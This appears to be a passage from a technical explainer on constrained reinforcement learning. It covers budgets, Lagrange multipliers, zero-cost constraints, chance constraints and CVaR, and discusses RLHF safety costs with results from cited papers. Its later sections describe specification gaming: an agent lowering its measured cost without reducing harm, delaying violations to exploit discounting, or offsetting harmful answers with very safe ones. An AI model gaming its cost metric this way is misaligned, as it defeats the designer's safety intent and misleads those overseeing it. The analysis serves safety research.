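| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID update | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

None of these met the budget, but the dual update raised λ too slowly. Each unit of cost added only 0.00004 to λ, so λ took about 13,500 units of cost to reach 0.54. On four other maps, λ ended between 0.025 and 0.5. Training stopped when the growth predicted in theory had barely started.

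The two highest multipliers, which put the most weight on cost, made the agents less successful and still gave the worst possible cost. Under the PID update, λ passed 8 within 600 steps, before the agents had learned to fight, and they learned to avoid combat until time ran out. Winning quickly would have been their best strategy even if they had cared only about cost, since it loses the fewest units. They probably never discovered this because early fights went badly and the penalty for hiding came only at the end.

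These results come from three runs per setting on one map. In a second test, on a simulated half-cheetah with a budget of 5, the multiplier λ also adjusted slowly. Runs with the dual update ended at a cost of 18.2, while two sets of runs with λ fixed at 1 ended at 0.6 and 2.4 with about the same return. So the budget was feasible, and the cost predictions were good enough to meet it.

### The safety paradox

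Even an accurate cost model can get worse as the agent becomes safer, because a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from. The less accurate estimates of danger then make the policy less safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

Their measure of danger in a state x is

F(x) = E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is close to 1 when a violation is imminent, and exactly 0 when the policy will never commit one. If the agent estimates F by averaging over K episodes that start from x, Yang and colleagues prove that its expected relative error is at most

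|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. Under some further assumptions, a safer policy has a larger σ as well as a larger μ, so the bound rises.

An upper bound on the error can rise without the error rising, but both rise in the following random walk. Suppose a hazard is 10 steps away, and at each step a robot moves one step closer with probability p and one step back otherwise. A reckless robot with p = 0.9 takes 12.5 steps on average to reach the hazard, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A more careful one with p = 0.6 takes 50 steps, with a standard deviation of 35. (Yang and colleagues use the same kind of example, but their formula overstates the variance by a factor equal to the hazard's distance.) At γ = 0.97 and with 100 episodes each, the typical error in F is 0.8% for the reckless robot and 6% for the careful one. The bound rises much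 faster, from under 2% to over 500%, so its size is a poor guide to the actual error.

The gap is wider when both robots take the same number of steps. In 1,250 steps, the reckless robot completes 100 episodes, while the careful one completes only about 25 and has a typical error of 12%.

The paradox makes rare dangers hard to learn about, but Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that it inherently prevents policies from reaching zero violations. Their theorem covers only states from which the policy is bound to commit a violation eventually. If a policy never commits one, its experience correctly gives F = 0.

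### Near-zero cost without a collapse

Yang and colleagues' remedy, FDPI, trains a second policy to commit violations while staying close to the main one. When the main policy seems safe in more than 95% of states, FDPI uses the second policy to collect half of the data and reweights that data to account for its different source. FDPI extends FPI, which reached strictly zero violations on low-dimensional tasks in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Both algorithms optimize only reward in states they classify as safe and only safety elsewhere, so they have no cost multiplier that could grow.

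The experiments cover 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 2 million steps per run. The budget was 0 throughout, which makes them a useful test of older methods too. Results for three tasks, averaged over the last 10% of training, were:

| Method | Goal: cost | Goal: return | Push: cost | Push: return | Humanoid: cost | Humanoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 251 |
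| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.55 | 3.8 | 5.17 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 1,300 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 14.7 | 2.27 | 14.5 | 0.10 | 5,213 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 0.58 | 24.7 | 0.38 | 21.1 | 0.05 | 5,229 |
| FPI | 0.61 | 26.5 | 0.78 | 19.1 | 0.09 | 5,351 |
| FDPI | 0.09 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 22.7 | 0.01 | 5,270 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did badly under a zero budget, as they did in He et al. CPO had little cost and almost no return, while PPO-Lagrangian had higher cost and higher return. CPO never broke the speed limit on Humanoid, but this means little because the humanoid hadn't learned to run and so couldn't break it.

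FDPI had almost no violations and still earned high returns. In earlier experiments, Spoor and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian agents reached a return of just 6.6 in Goal with a budget of 10, after 35 million steps. If the two versions of the task are equally hard, much of the steep trade-off between cost and return that Spoor and colleagues measured comes from PPO rather than the task.

The second policy can't explain most of FDPI's performance, because an algorithm with a fixed penalty of 1 per unsafe step came close to FDPI on all three tasks. That algorithm and the other strong methods in the table build on SAC or a variant of it, which reuses old data and so typically learns more from 2 million steps than PPO does. SAC-Lagrangian also avoided a collapse, although its multiplier λ could never fall. With the settings Yang and colleagues list, λ can have risen to only about 10 by the end, assuming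 its updates use the same optimizer as the networks.

FDPI differs from FPI only in adding a second policy. This addition cut the cost in Goal from 0.61 to 0.09 and eliminated FPI's late spikes in cost. It also put about ten times as many violations in the replay data on most tasks, and estimates of F were more accurate on the four tasks where Yang and colleagues checked them. In Push, the cost fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but that drop is smaller than the variation between seeds.

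FDPI also relaxes the zero budget in practice. Because its estimates of F are almost never exactly 0, it treats any state with an estimate of up to 0.1 as safe. At a discount of 0.97, that includes a state from which a violation is certain 76 steps later. Even with FDPI, removing the last few violations reduced return. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 lowered the average cost, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, from 0.003 to below 0.0005, and the average return from 0.94 to 0.88. Training also deliberately includes extra violations, so the method is suitable only for simulators.

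Other methods in the same set-up can still fail badly under a zero budget. On the SafetyHopper task, CPO had an average cost of 520 and a return of −4,599, while FDPI had a cost of 0.33 and a return of 3,119.

### Telling an infeasible budget from other failures

If λ rises while cost stays over budget, the budget may be infeasible, learning may be slow, or the cost estimate may be faulty. Raising the budget is appropriate only if it is infeasible. In the other cases, a larger budget would permit harm that the agent could have learned to avoid.

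The quickest way to check whether a budget is feasible is to look for any policy that meets it, even one that doesn't do the task. A robot that stands still or follows a simple script is enough if its measured cost is within the budget. The designer should also test the trained agent with exploration switched off, since random actions may account for all of the cost above the budget.

If no such policy is available, the designer can train an agent on cost alone. The agent then has no reward to trade off against cost and only has to get the cost as low as it can. For the delivery robot with pedestrians passing its depot, cost-only training would settle at 0.02, and a budget of 0.01 would look infeasible. CPO's run at a budget of −1 was close to such a test, and it showed that zero cost was attainable in Safety Gym.

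The test can show that a budget is feasible but not that it is impossible, because an agent that goes over budget may simply have trained badly. In the StarCraft battle, agents with too much weight on cost ended at a cost of 8, while others got below 2. A designer who relied on cost-only training there might have wrongly concluded that a budget of 4 was impossible.

Training at several fixed multipliers helps to separate the remaining explanations, as does comparing predicted with measured cost on the steps where violations occur:

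| Check | Infeasible budget | Slow learning or slow multiplier | Faulty cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on cost alone | Cost levels off above the budget | Cost keeps falling and may reach the budget | Cost barely falls |
| Raise a fixed multiplier | Cost falls, then levels off above the budget | Cost falls, unless the agent hasn't learned the task yet | Cost barely changes |
| Predict cost on unsafe steps | Predictions roughly match | Predictions roughly match | Predictions are close to zero |

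The last check has to focus on unsafe steps because a low average error can hide missed violations. If violations happen on one step in 1,000, a model that always predicts zero has an average error of only 0.001. CA-MAMBA's cost predictions had an average bias below 1% of the real cost in the marine battle, but Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the model predicts the steps on which a unit is lost.

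Slow learning is the hardest to rule out, because a plateau can last for most of a run. Shmueli and Shperberg trained a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 0 on a StarCraft battle between three Stalkers and three Zealots. After 1 million steps, the team was still winning no battles and had the maximum cost of 3, the same as after 100,000 steps. By 5 million steps, it was winning essentially every battle at an average cost of 0.01.

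## What does meeting the budget guarantee?

A budget on expected cost limits only the average. After 5 million steps, for example, Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft team had an average cost of 0.01 per battle, which could mean losing one unit in every 100 battles or all three units in one battle out of 300. Designers usually want a more specific limit, such as one on what happens in any one episode or to any one person.

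### Averaging over episodes

Three very different agents meet a budget of exactly 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode:

| Unsafe steps | Average | Episodes with more than 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 0% |
| 1,000 in one episode out of 40, none in the rest | 25 | 2.5% |
| 26 in 25 episodes out of 26, none in the rest | 25 | 96% |

A designer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per trip would accept only the first agent.

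Markov's inequality gives the strongest guarantee that an average can support by itself. If a cost is never negative, the chance that an episode's cost reaches k is at most the expected cost divided by k. With an indicator cost and no discounting, any episode with a violation costs at least 1, so

Pr(any violation in an episode) ≤ J_C(π) ≤ d.

A budget of d = 0.01 usefully guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. At d = 25 the bound is 2,500%, so every episode could contain one. The same inequality limits fully unsafe episodes to 25/1,000 = 2.5% and episodes with 26 or more unsafe steps to 25/26 ≈ 96%, so the last two agents in the table are the worst the budget allows.

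Small budgets are harder to enforce because training has to estimate how often a rare event occurs from only a few episodes. Ray and colleagues used 30 episodes per update for their two simpler robots. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, 74% of 30-episode batches contain none. With d = 0.01, the multiplier λ would fall slightly after most updates and rise sharply after the rest.

Trained agents are rarely as extreme as the ones in the table, but their costs still vary a lot between episodes. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, trained agents on two Safety Gym tasks to be unsafe on at most 10% of steps. They then ran 100 test episodes and counted how many exceeded 10%:

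| Method | Button: unsafe steps | Button: episodes over 10% | Goal: unsafe steps | Goal: episodes over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 13.2% | 73 | 16.7% | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.5% | 52 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.1% | 66 | 9.8% | 47 |
| FAC (their method) | 6.4% | 3 | 6.1% | 8 |

Of the three standard methods, only PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average, and only in Goal. Even there, it exceeded 10% in 47 of 100 episodes. An agent that uses its whole budget would be expected to exceed it in about half of its episodes if its costs are spread evenly around the average.

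A budget also averages over starting positions. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that must brake for an obstacle and can slow down by at most 5 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 10 meters to stop, so it can avoid a crash if it starts 12 meters away but not 8. A policy can meet an ordinary budget despite crashing from positions where the car could have stopped, as long as enough other starts are safe. FAC instead limits the expected cost from each starting state separately, using a neural network that outputs a different multiplier for every state. Where no policy can meet the limit, that state's multiplier keeps rising, which Ma and colleagues use as a warning sign. In one episode, a robot hemmed in by moving blocks had a very high multiplier. It turned and waited, and the multiplier fell once a block had moved away.

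FAC's results are good, but part of the improvement comes from its lower average. It left more than a third of its budget unused, and any method averaging 6% would have fewer episodes above 10%. A fairer test would also have run PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 6%. FAC's return in Goal was also lower, at 7.5 against 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian.

When every starting state can be made safe, limiting the expected cost from each one can't yield more return than limiting the average, because any policy that meets the limit from every start also meets it on average. Ma and colleagues present a theorem that the stricter requirement yields at least as much return, which in this case can hold only as a tie. The limit for each start is still on expected cost, so from a given position the robot may be safe 39 times and out of control the fortieth.

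### Discounted budgets

The budget in theoretical work usually limits discounted cost, but designers usually count unsafe steps. At γ = 0.99, a robot that is unsafe on 25 of 1,000 steps, spread evenly, has an undiscounted cost of 25 but a discounted cost of about 2.5. A designer who applies the usual budget of 25 to the discounted cost therefore permits 250 unsafe steps per episode.

The remedy is to multiply the permitted rate by the sum of the discount weights, as Roy and colleagues do. For an N-step episode that sum is (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), so Ma and colleagues' 10% limit becomes a discounted budget of about 10. The conversion assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly through the episode, and it can be badly wrong when they aren't. A violation at step 500 counts only 0.0066 times as much as one at the start. A discounted budget of 2.5 therefore allows only two unsafe steps if the robot is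 unsafe from the start, but a robot that is safe for the first 367 steps can be unsafe on all of the remaining 633.

Lim and Yoo point out that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum even though the theory uses discounting, and that the limit and the cost must be on the same scale. They estimate cost in two ways. In the first, they add up the costs in the latest batch and compare the total with the task's limit of 25. In the second, they average the cost critic's predictions, which are discounted at 0.99, and compare the result with a limit on the critic's scale.

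Lim and Yoo don't give a formula for converting the limit, but their results suggest that they converted it. With the critic's estimate and no safety margin, the simple robot had between 28 and 30 unsafe steps per episode. An unconstrained robot has around 50 on similar tasks, for which a critic would predict a discounted cost of about 5. If Lim and Yoo had compared that prediction with the unconverted limit of 25, the constraint would have had no effect. The critic's estimate was still less reliable than adding up the costs. With a safety margin, the simple robot's cost was between 24.5 and 26.9 using the critic and between 13.9 and 21.2 using added-up costs. Lim and Yoo explain that their margin doesn't cover errors in the critic.

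In practice, late violations count for more than the 633-step example suggests. Ray and colleagues constrain the undiscounted sum, so a violation at step 900 counts in full toward the budget. Typical implementations also weight every step of an episode equally when training the policy.

Delayed harm remains a problem because the critic still discounts from the moment of each decision. The documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* lists γ = 0.99 for its baselines. At that value, harm that occurs 500 steps after an action counts about 1/150 as much as immediate harm when the agent learns whether to take the action. The multiplier can make up for this only by growing about 150 times larger, which would overpenalize immediate harms.

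A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem. At γ = 0.999, a violation 500 steps away has a weight of 0.61, and a 2.5% rate over 1,000 steps converts to a budget of about 15.8. But the critic then has to predict much further ahead, which is harder. The same trade-off arises in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025), which limits how far a treatment policy strays from the patient records it learned from. The paper recommends a discount factor close to 1 and a fairly short planning horizon, so that errors in its patient model don't build up.

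### Brief and prolonged violations

Ray and colleagues defend summing costs by arguing that equal sums typically mean equal risk. This is plausible when every unsafe step is about equally dangerous, but an indicator cost gives the same total for 25 separate one-step visits to a danger zone as for one 25-step stay. The long stay is probably worse if the zone is hot, while the separate visits are probably worse if each one is a collision with a person.

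Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose a measure for the first kind of danger in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, is the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. An episode with unsafe runs of 3, 7 and 2 steps contributes 7 to the average. They apply EMCC during training because they want to know how dangerous an agent's exploration is, as well as how safe the final policy is.

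They argue that total cost doesn't distinguish rare, severe events from common, mild ones, and that this can encourage risky behavior. EMCC distinguishes some of these cases. For example, an agent with 25 isolated unsafe steps per episode scores 1, while an agent with 25 consecutive unsafe steps scores 25, although their total costs are equal.

However, EMCC measures only how long a violation lasts, which is one part of its severity. A fatal collision that lasts a single step scores 1, while spending ten steps just inside a danger zone scores 10. An agent that alternates between safe and unsafe steps also scores only 1, despite being unsafe half the time. EMCC is therefore more useful alongside total cost than in place of it.

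A designer who knows that long violations are worse can build this into the cost. Suppose the cost is 1 on the first step of a run of consecutive unsafe steps, 2 on the second, 3 on the third and so on. Twenty-five isolated unsafe steps still have a total cost of 25, but a run of 25 has a total cost of 325. The agent has to observe how long the current run has lasted, because otherwise the cost would depend on something missing from the state. The budget also becomes harder to interpret, since it is no longer a number of unsafe steps.

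### Averaging over users

Language-model training averages costs over prompts, so safe answers to some users can offset harmful answers to others. The problem is worse than for robots, whose safest possible episode has a cost of 0 and uses none of the budget. Learned harmfulness costs can be negative, so a very safe answer adds room in the budget for harmful ones.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts, and a positive cost means an answer is unsafe. One answer has a cost of −10 and the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a budget of 0 even though half of the answers are unsafe.

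The average also depends on how often users send each prompt. If more than two-thirds of users send the second prompt, the same model exceeds its budget. Anyone who wants the harmful answer can send the second prompt every time, and the −10 on the other prompt offers no protection in that case.

Their method, RePO, replaces each response's cost C with max(C, 0), so answers safer than required earn no credit. In the example, the average becomes 2.5 instead of −2.5. Requiring the new average to be 0 means every response has to be safe. Because this is a zero budget on a cost that is never negative, the multiplier again can't fall. Peng and colleagues note that strict feasibility may not hold here, which makes it very likely that the Lagrangian and constrained problems no longer have the same best value. They also cap λ.

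RePO also limits how much a large λ can reduce helpfulness. It sorts each batch into safe and unsafe responses, then trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, at full weight, and uses (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) only for the unsafe ones. In ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, a large λ shrinks the weight on reward for every response.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF, which uses PPO-Lagrangian with a budget on average cost, on two small language models:

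| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | n/a |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | n/a |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF met its budget by a wide margin in both cases, but 9% of one model's responses and 23% of the other's were unsafe, which can't be seen from the average cost alone.

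It is less clear how much of RePO's advantage comes from ending compensation. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO also had a much lower average cost, so a stricter budget might have achieved some of the same improvement. The averages are closer on Alpaca-7B, but there Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had released, so the two training runs may differ in other ways. A separate experiment gives more direct evidence because it started from a model whose average cost was already below 0, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training against the average did not make this model any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

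The same learned cost model both trained and judged these systems, and its threshold for a safe response is a cost of 0, where annotators would be evenly split on whether the response is safe. GPT-4, judging responses to a largely different set of prompts, rated 72% of RePO's responses on Alpaca-7B safe, against 51% for Safe RLHF. RePO still led, but it fell well short of making every response safe.

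Most later work still constrains the average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a max, but takes it after averaging, so its penalty depends on max(average cost − d, 0), which is zero in the two-prompt example at d = 0. The paper argues that enforcing safety on every sample would require optimizing against the single worst response, which would be brittle. This is a reasonable objection to a hard limit on the worst case, but it doesn't apply to RePO, which averages over all the unsafe responses in a batch.

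Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model's true average cost is within budget, because training uses only samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the constraint holds with high probability. If the constraint is on expected harmfulness, a designer can then be confident about the average, but a model that gives some users harmful answers can still satisfy the constraint.

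In 2026, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applied an expected-cost limit without retraining the model. In its simplest version, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score, which is helpfulness minus λ times cost. The same λ is used for all users and is set using a small set of calibration prompts. Suppose λ = 2, and the model generates a harmful answer with a helpfulness of 12 and a cost of 5, and a refusal with a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −0.5. The harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1, so the system returns the harmful answer. The method allows this as long as the average cost over prompts stays within the limit.

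### Spending the budget

When allowing more cost makes more reward possible, the best policy within the budget uses the whole budget. With d = 1, the delivery robot takes the shortcut in 47% of episodes, although it would come too close to pedestrians only a tenth as often if it always took the long route.

Specification gaming means meeting a specification as written while defeating its purpose. Whether the robot is doing this depends on what the designer meant by a budget of 1. If the city decided that one close pass per trip was acceptable, the robot is doing what it was asked to do. A humanoid that runs exactly at its speed limit is even more clearly not gaming its specification, since nobody expects it to run more slowly than the rules require.

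Suppose instead that the designer meant the budget to cover unavoidable close passes, since pedestrians sometimes step out unexpectedly. The robot's deliberate shortcuts then go against the designer's intentions. But the mistake is in the specification, because expected cost weights deliberate and unavoidable close passes equally. Anyone who works through the objective can predict that the robot will take the shortcut.

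"Gaming" fits better when an agent lowers its measured cost without reducing the harm. One example is the cost used by He and colleagues, which went back down when a robot retreated, so the robot could drive through a hazard at no net cost. Another would be an agent that learned to delay its violations because later costs are discounted. Lowering the budget wouldn't fix either problem, because the cost itself is wrong.

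Critics of constrained reinforcement learning make a broader version of this point. According to Ray and colleagues, these critics argue that designers can get cost functions wrong just as they can reward functions, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn cost functions from human judgments, as they can reward functions, and that costs may transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product may need a new reward, but it should still avoid hitting people.

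This is a good argument for separating costs from rewards, but it applies less well to the budget. The tolerable amount of contact depends on the robot's weight and speed, so a designer who reuses the cost function still has to choose d again.

If less cost is always better, the designer can combine the budget with a modest fixed penalty. With a penalty of 3 per close pass, the long route scores 5.7 and the shortcut scores 4, so the robot takes the long route and leaves 0.9 of its budget unused. The budget still limits cost in case the penalty is too weak. Lowering d to 0.1 would have the same effect here, but the designer would have to know that 0.1 was attainable.

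### What zero expected cost guarantees

Most of these gaps close if the expected cost is exactly zero and the cost can't be negative. Any chance of a violation would raise the average above zero, so violations must have zero probability. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the expected future cost from a given state is zero if and only if the policy is certain to stay safe from there on.

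With a budget of zero, discounting no longer matters, because even a violation at step 500 pushes the total above zero. The length of violations doesn't matter either, since a policy that meets the budget has none. Averaging over starting positions is also harmless, because no start has a negative cost to offset another's violations. For language models, averaging is harmless with RePO's max(C, 0) but not with the original cost, which can be negative.

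The guarantee applies only to the harms that the cost function includes and the conditions that the average covers. A robot with zero expected cost in an empty warehouse may still run into people in a crowded one.

A discounted cost that is merely close to zero guarantees far less. In a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99, a violation on the last step adds only 0.000044 to the discounted cost. A policy can therefore meet a discounted budget of 0.01 and still commit a violation in every episode, as long as the violations come late enough. Using Markov's inequality to limit violations to 1% of episodes requires a discounted budget of about 0.00000044, compared with 0.01 without discounting.

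No finite test can show that an expected cost is exactly zero. If the chance of a violation in an episode is p, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n episodes without a violation, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

One clean batch of 30 episodes, the amount Ray and colleagues used per update, supports only the claim that the rate is below about 10%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean episodes. In Safety Gym that is 300 million steps, 30 times as long as Ray and colleagues' training runs for the simpler robots. The calculation assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble real use. Episodes from earlier in training don't count toward n, because a different policy produced them.

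### When an average is the right measure

For some costs, the average is what the designer cares about. Suppose a motor wears out after 250,000 units of wear and the budget allows an average of 25 per episode. The motor should then last about 10,000 episodes, however the wear is distributed among them. Even if only one episode in 40 caused wear, at 1,000 units each time, the total after 10,000 episodes would typically be within about 6% of 250,000. The average is also what matters for minor faults such as dented packages, if the company just pays for each one.

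This reply also applies to some serious harms. If every unsafe step carries the same small risk of injury, the expected number of injuries across a large fleet depends only on the average number of unsafe steps. A city that wants as few injuries as possible should be indifferent between a fleet whose robots are unsafe for 25 steps on every trip and a fleet in which one trip in 40 is unsafe for all 1,000 steps. To prefer the first fleet, the city has to believe that harm grows faster than the number of unsafe steps in a trip, or that concentrating the risk on a few people is unfair. Both beliefs are often reasonable. For example, a person can step away from a robot that briefly comes too close, but may not escape one that is out of control for 1,000 steps.

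The right measure can depend on what is being averaged. For an underwater vehicle, it makes sense to average power over one mission but not across missions, because each mission has to run on its own battery. If the battery holds 3,000 watt-hours and the vehicle needs 2,000 on half of its missions and 4,000 on the other half, it meets an average budget of 3,000 but runs out of power on every 4,000 watt-hour mission.

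## Which other constraints say "never" or "rarely" more directly?

Suppose a city allows the delivery robot on its streets only if it collides with someone in at most one episode in 1,000. If every step of contact has a cost of 1, an ordinary budget of 0.001 enforces this limit. But if a typical collision lasts 20 steps, the same budget allows only one collision in 20,000 episodes, which is far stricter than the city's rule. Other constraints match the rule's wording more closely, and some forbid collisions entirely.

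### Limiting the chance of any collision

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode:

Pr(every step of the episode is safe) ≥ 1 − δ.

The designer defines which states are safe and picks δ, which is 0.001 for the city's rule. A collision's duration no longer matters, because the first unsafe step makes the whole episode unsafe.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, relate the chance constraint to a budget on unsafe steps. In episodes of N steps, meeting a budget of δ guarantees the chance constraint, and meeting the chance constraint guarantees a budget of δN. At δ = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance constraint is therefore at most as strict as a budget of 0.001 and at least as strict as a budget of 1. Using the stricter budget instead of the chance constraint lowers return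 by at most λ*δ(N − 1), where λ* is the stricter budget's optimal multiplier. At δ = 0 the two requirements are identical, since both rule out every unsafe step.

Standard training methods need a cost that adds up step by step, and the probability of a safe episode doesn't. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters:

∇ Pr(safe episode) = E[G Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

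G is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that makes the action taken at step t more likely. A safe episode makes all its actions more likely, while an unsafe one contributes nothing, even if only its last step was unsafe. A refined version replaces G at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, or with 0 if the episode is already unsafe. This lets the agent learn from the safe part of an episode that later becomes unsafe.

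The multiplier λ rises by η(1 − δ) after an unsafe episode and falls by ηδ after a safe one. At δ = 0.001, it takes 999 safe episodes to cancel one unsafe episode. At δ = 0, safe episodes no longer lower λ, so this constraint has the same problem as a zero cost budget. The proof that λ stays bounded also fails, because it assumes strict feasibility.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander that had to stay below a speed limit throughout at least 95% of its landings. An unconstrained agent stayed below the limit in 84.3% of landings, and an agent with an ordinary constraint on unsafe steps did so in 89.0%. Agents with the chance constraint reached 93.3% with the basic gradient and 95.3% with the refined one, and the refined version earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained agent.

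It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from the constraint itself. Both formulations used a threshold of 95%. If the ordinary constraint required 95% of steps to be safe, it was the weaker requirement. If it instead used the strict budget that guarantees 95% safe landings, the agent failed to meet that budget, and the problem was in training.

They also tested Safety Gym tasks. In one, safety rose from 89.4% to 99.1% and the return from 7.9 to 14.6. They evaluated ten policies five times each. If each evaluation was one episode, the share of safe episodes would be a multiple of 2%. Neither percentage is, so they are probably shares of safe steps.

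A limit of one in 1,000 is 50 times stricter than the lander's 5%. At that rate, 97% of 30-episode batches contain no collision. In those batches, the basic gradient makes every action more likely, whether careful or not, and these changes cancel out only over a great many batches.

### Limiting the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. The designer chooses what share ε of episodes to include and requires

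CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d,

where C is an episode's total cost. At ε = 1 this is an ordinary budget. A smaller ε puts more weight on rare disasters. Of the agents compared earlier that average 25 unsafe steps, the one with exactly 25 in every episode has a CVaR of 25 at any ε. The one that is unsafe throughout one episode in 40 has a CVaR of 50 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 0.025.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) trains a cost critic that predicts the whole distribution of future costs instead of just the average. The policy maximizes reward minus λ times the predicted CVaR. The dual update compares d with the CVaR of recent real episodes, so λ still rises if the critic underestimates the costs. The average cost of the worst episodes is at least as high as the average over all episodes, so λ rises at least as fast as it would under an ordinary budget.

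With a cost limit of 25, the new method had the lowest average cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including one tie. On a task that limits a four-legged robot's speed, it had a return of 3,104 and a cost of 3.6, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 1,707 and a cost of 13.7. On a task where a simple robot drives to goals, the new method had a lower cost (16.9 against 20.0) but also a lower return (11.0 against 15.0).

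We can learn little about rare disasters from these results, because Keswani and colleagues report average costs rather than the costs of the worst episodes. They also set ε to 0.5, so their CVaR limit of 25 applies to the average cost of the worst half of episodes. A robot could meet that limit and still be unsafe for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 80. Lowering ε would rule this out but make the estimates less reliable. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most the critic's typical error divided by √ε, so the bound is 1.4 times the critic's error at ε = 0.5 and 32 times at ε = 0.001.

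For the city's rule, CVaR adds nothing. Suppose an episode has cost 1 if it contains a collision, which happens with probability p, and cost 0 otherwise. As long as p is below ε, the CVaR is p/ε, so limiting it to d is the same as setting an ordinary budget of εd. CVaR is worth the added complexity when some violations are much worse than others.

A CVaR constraint doesn't help with "never" either. If costs can't be negative, a CVaR of zero means that the average is zero too, and λ can only rise. λ can also keep rising under a strict positive limit. In a driving simulator with random traffic, Keswani and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on the cost of collisions and driving off the road, and every method they tested stayed above it. They blame traffic that no driver could have avoided. If they are right, the limit was infeasible, and λ would have kept rising however long training lasted.

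### A bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforce a limit on how often an episode's cost exceeds some level ℓ:

Pr(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

Instead of counting the episodes that exceed ℓ, they use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Pr(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for μ < ℓ.

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

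μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

The average cost must therefore be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit at ε = 0.02, and 31.6 below it at ε = 0.001. If the cost were normally distributed, about 2.1 and 3.1 standard deviations would be enough.

The extra caution seems justified. On two of the three tasks, trained agents had average costs five to six standard deviations below the limit. If costs had followed a bell curve, fewer than one episode in a million would have violated the limit, but the actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%.

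Their algorithm, Canary, extends CPO. It needs to estimate the average of C², which isn't a sum of ordinary step costs, but without discounting

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ),

where yₜ is the cost accumulated before step t. Adding yₜ to the agent's observation lets CPO treat each bracket as a step cost. Like CPO, Canary ignores reward when no nearby policy meets the constraints.

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with CPO using a CVaR constraint and with CPO using a yes-or-no cost for exceeding ℓ. They ran each method with 30 seeds at ε = 2%:

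| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds that met the 2% rule | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO with yes-or-no cost | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Simple robot drives to goals | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO with yes-or-no cost | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
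| Crossing an icy lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
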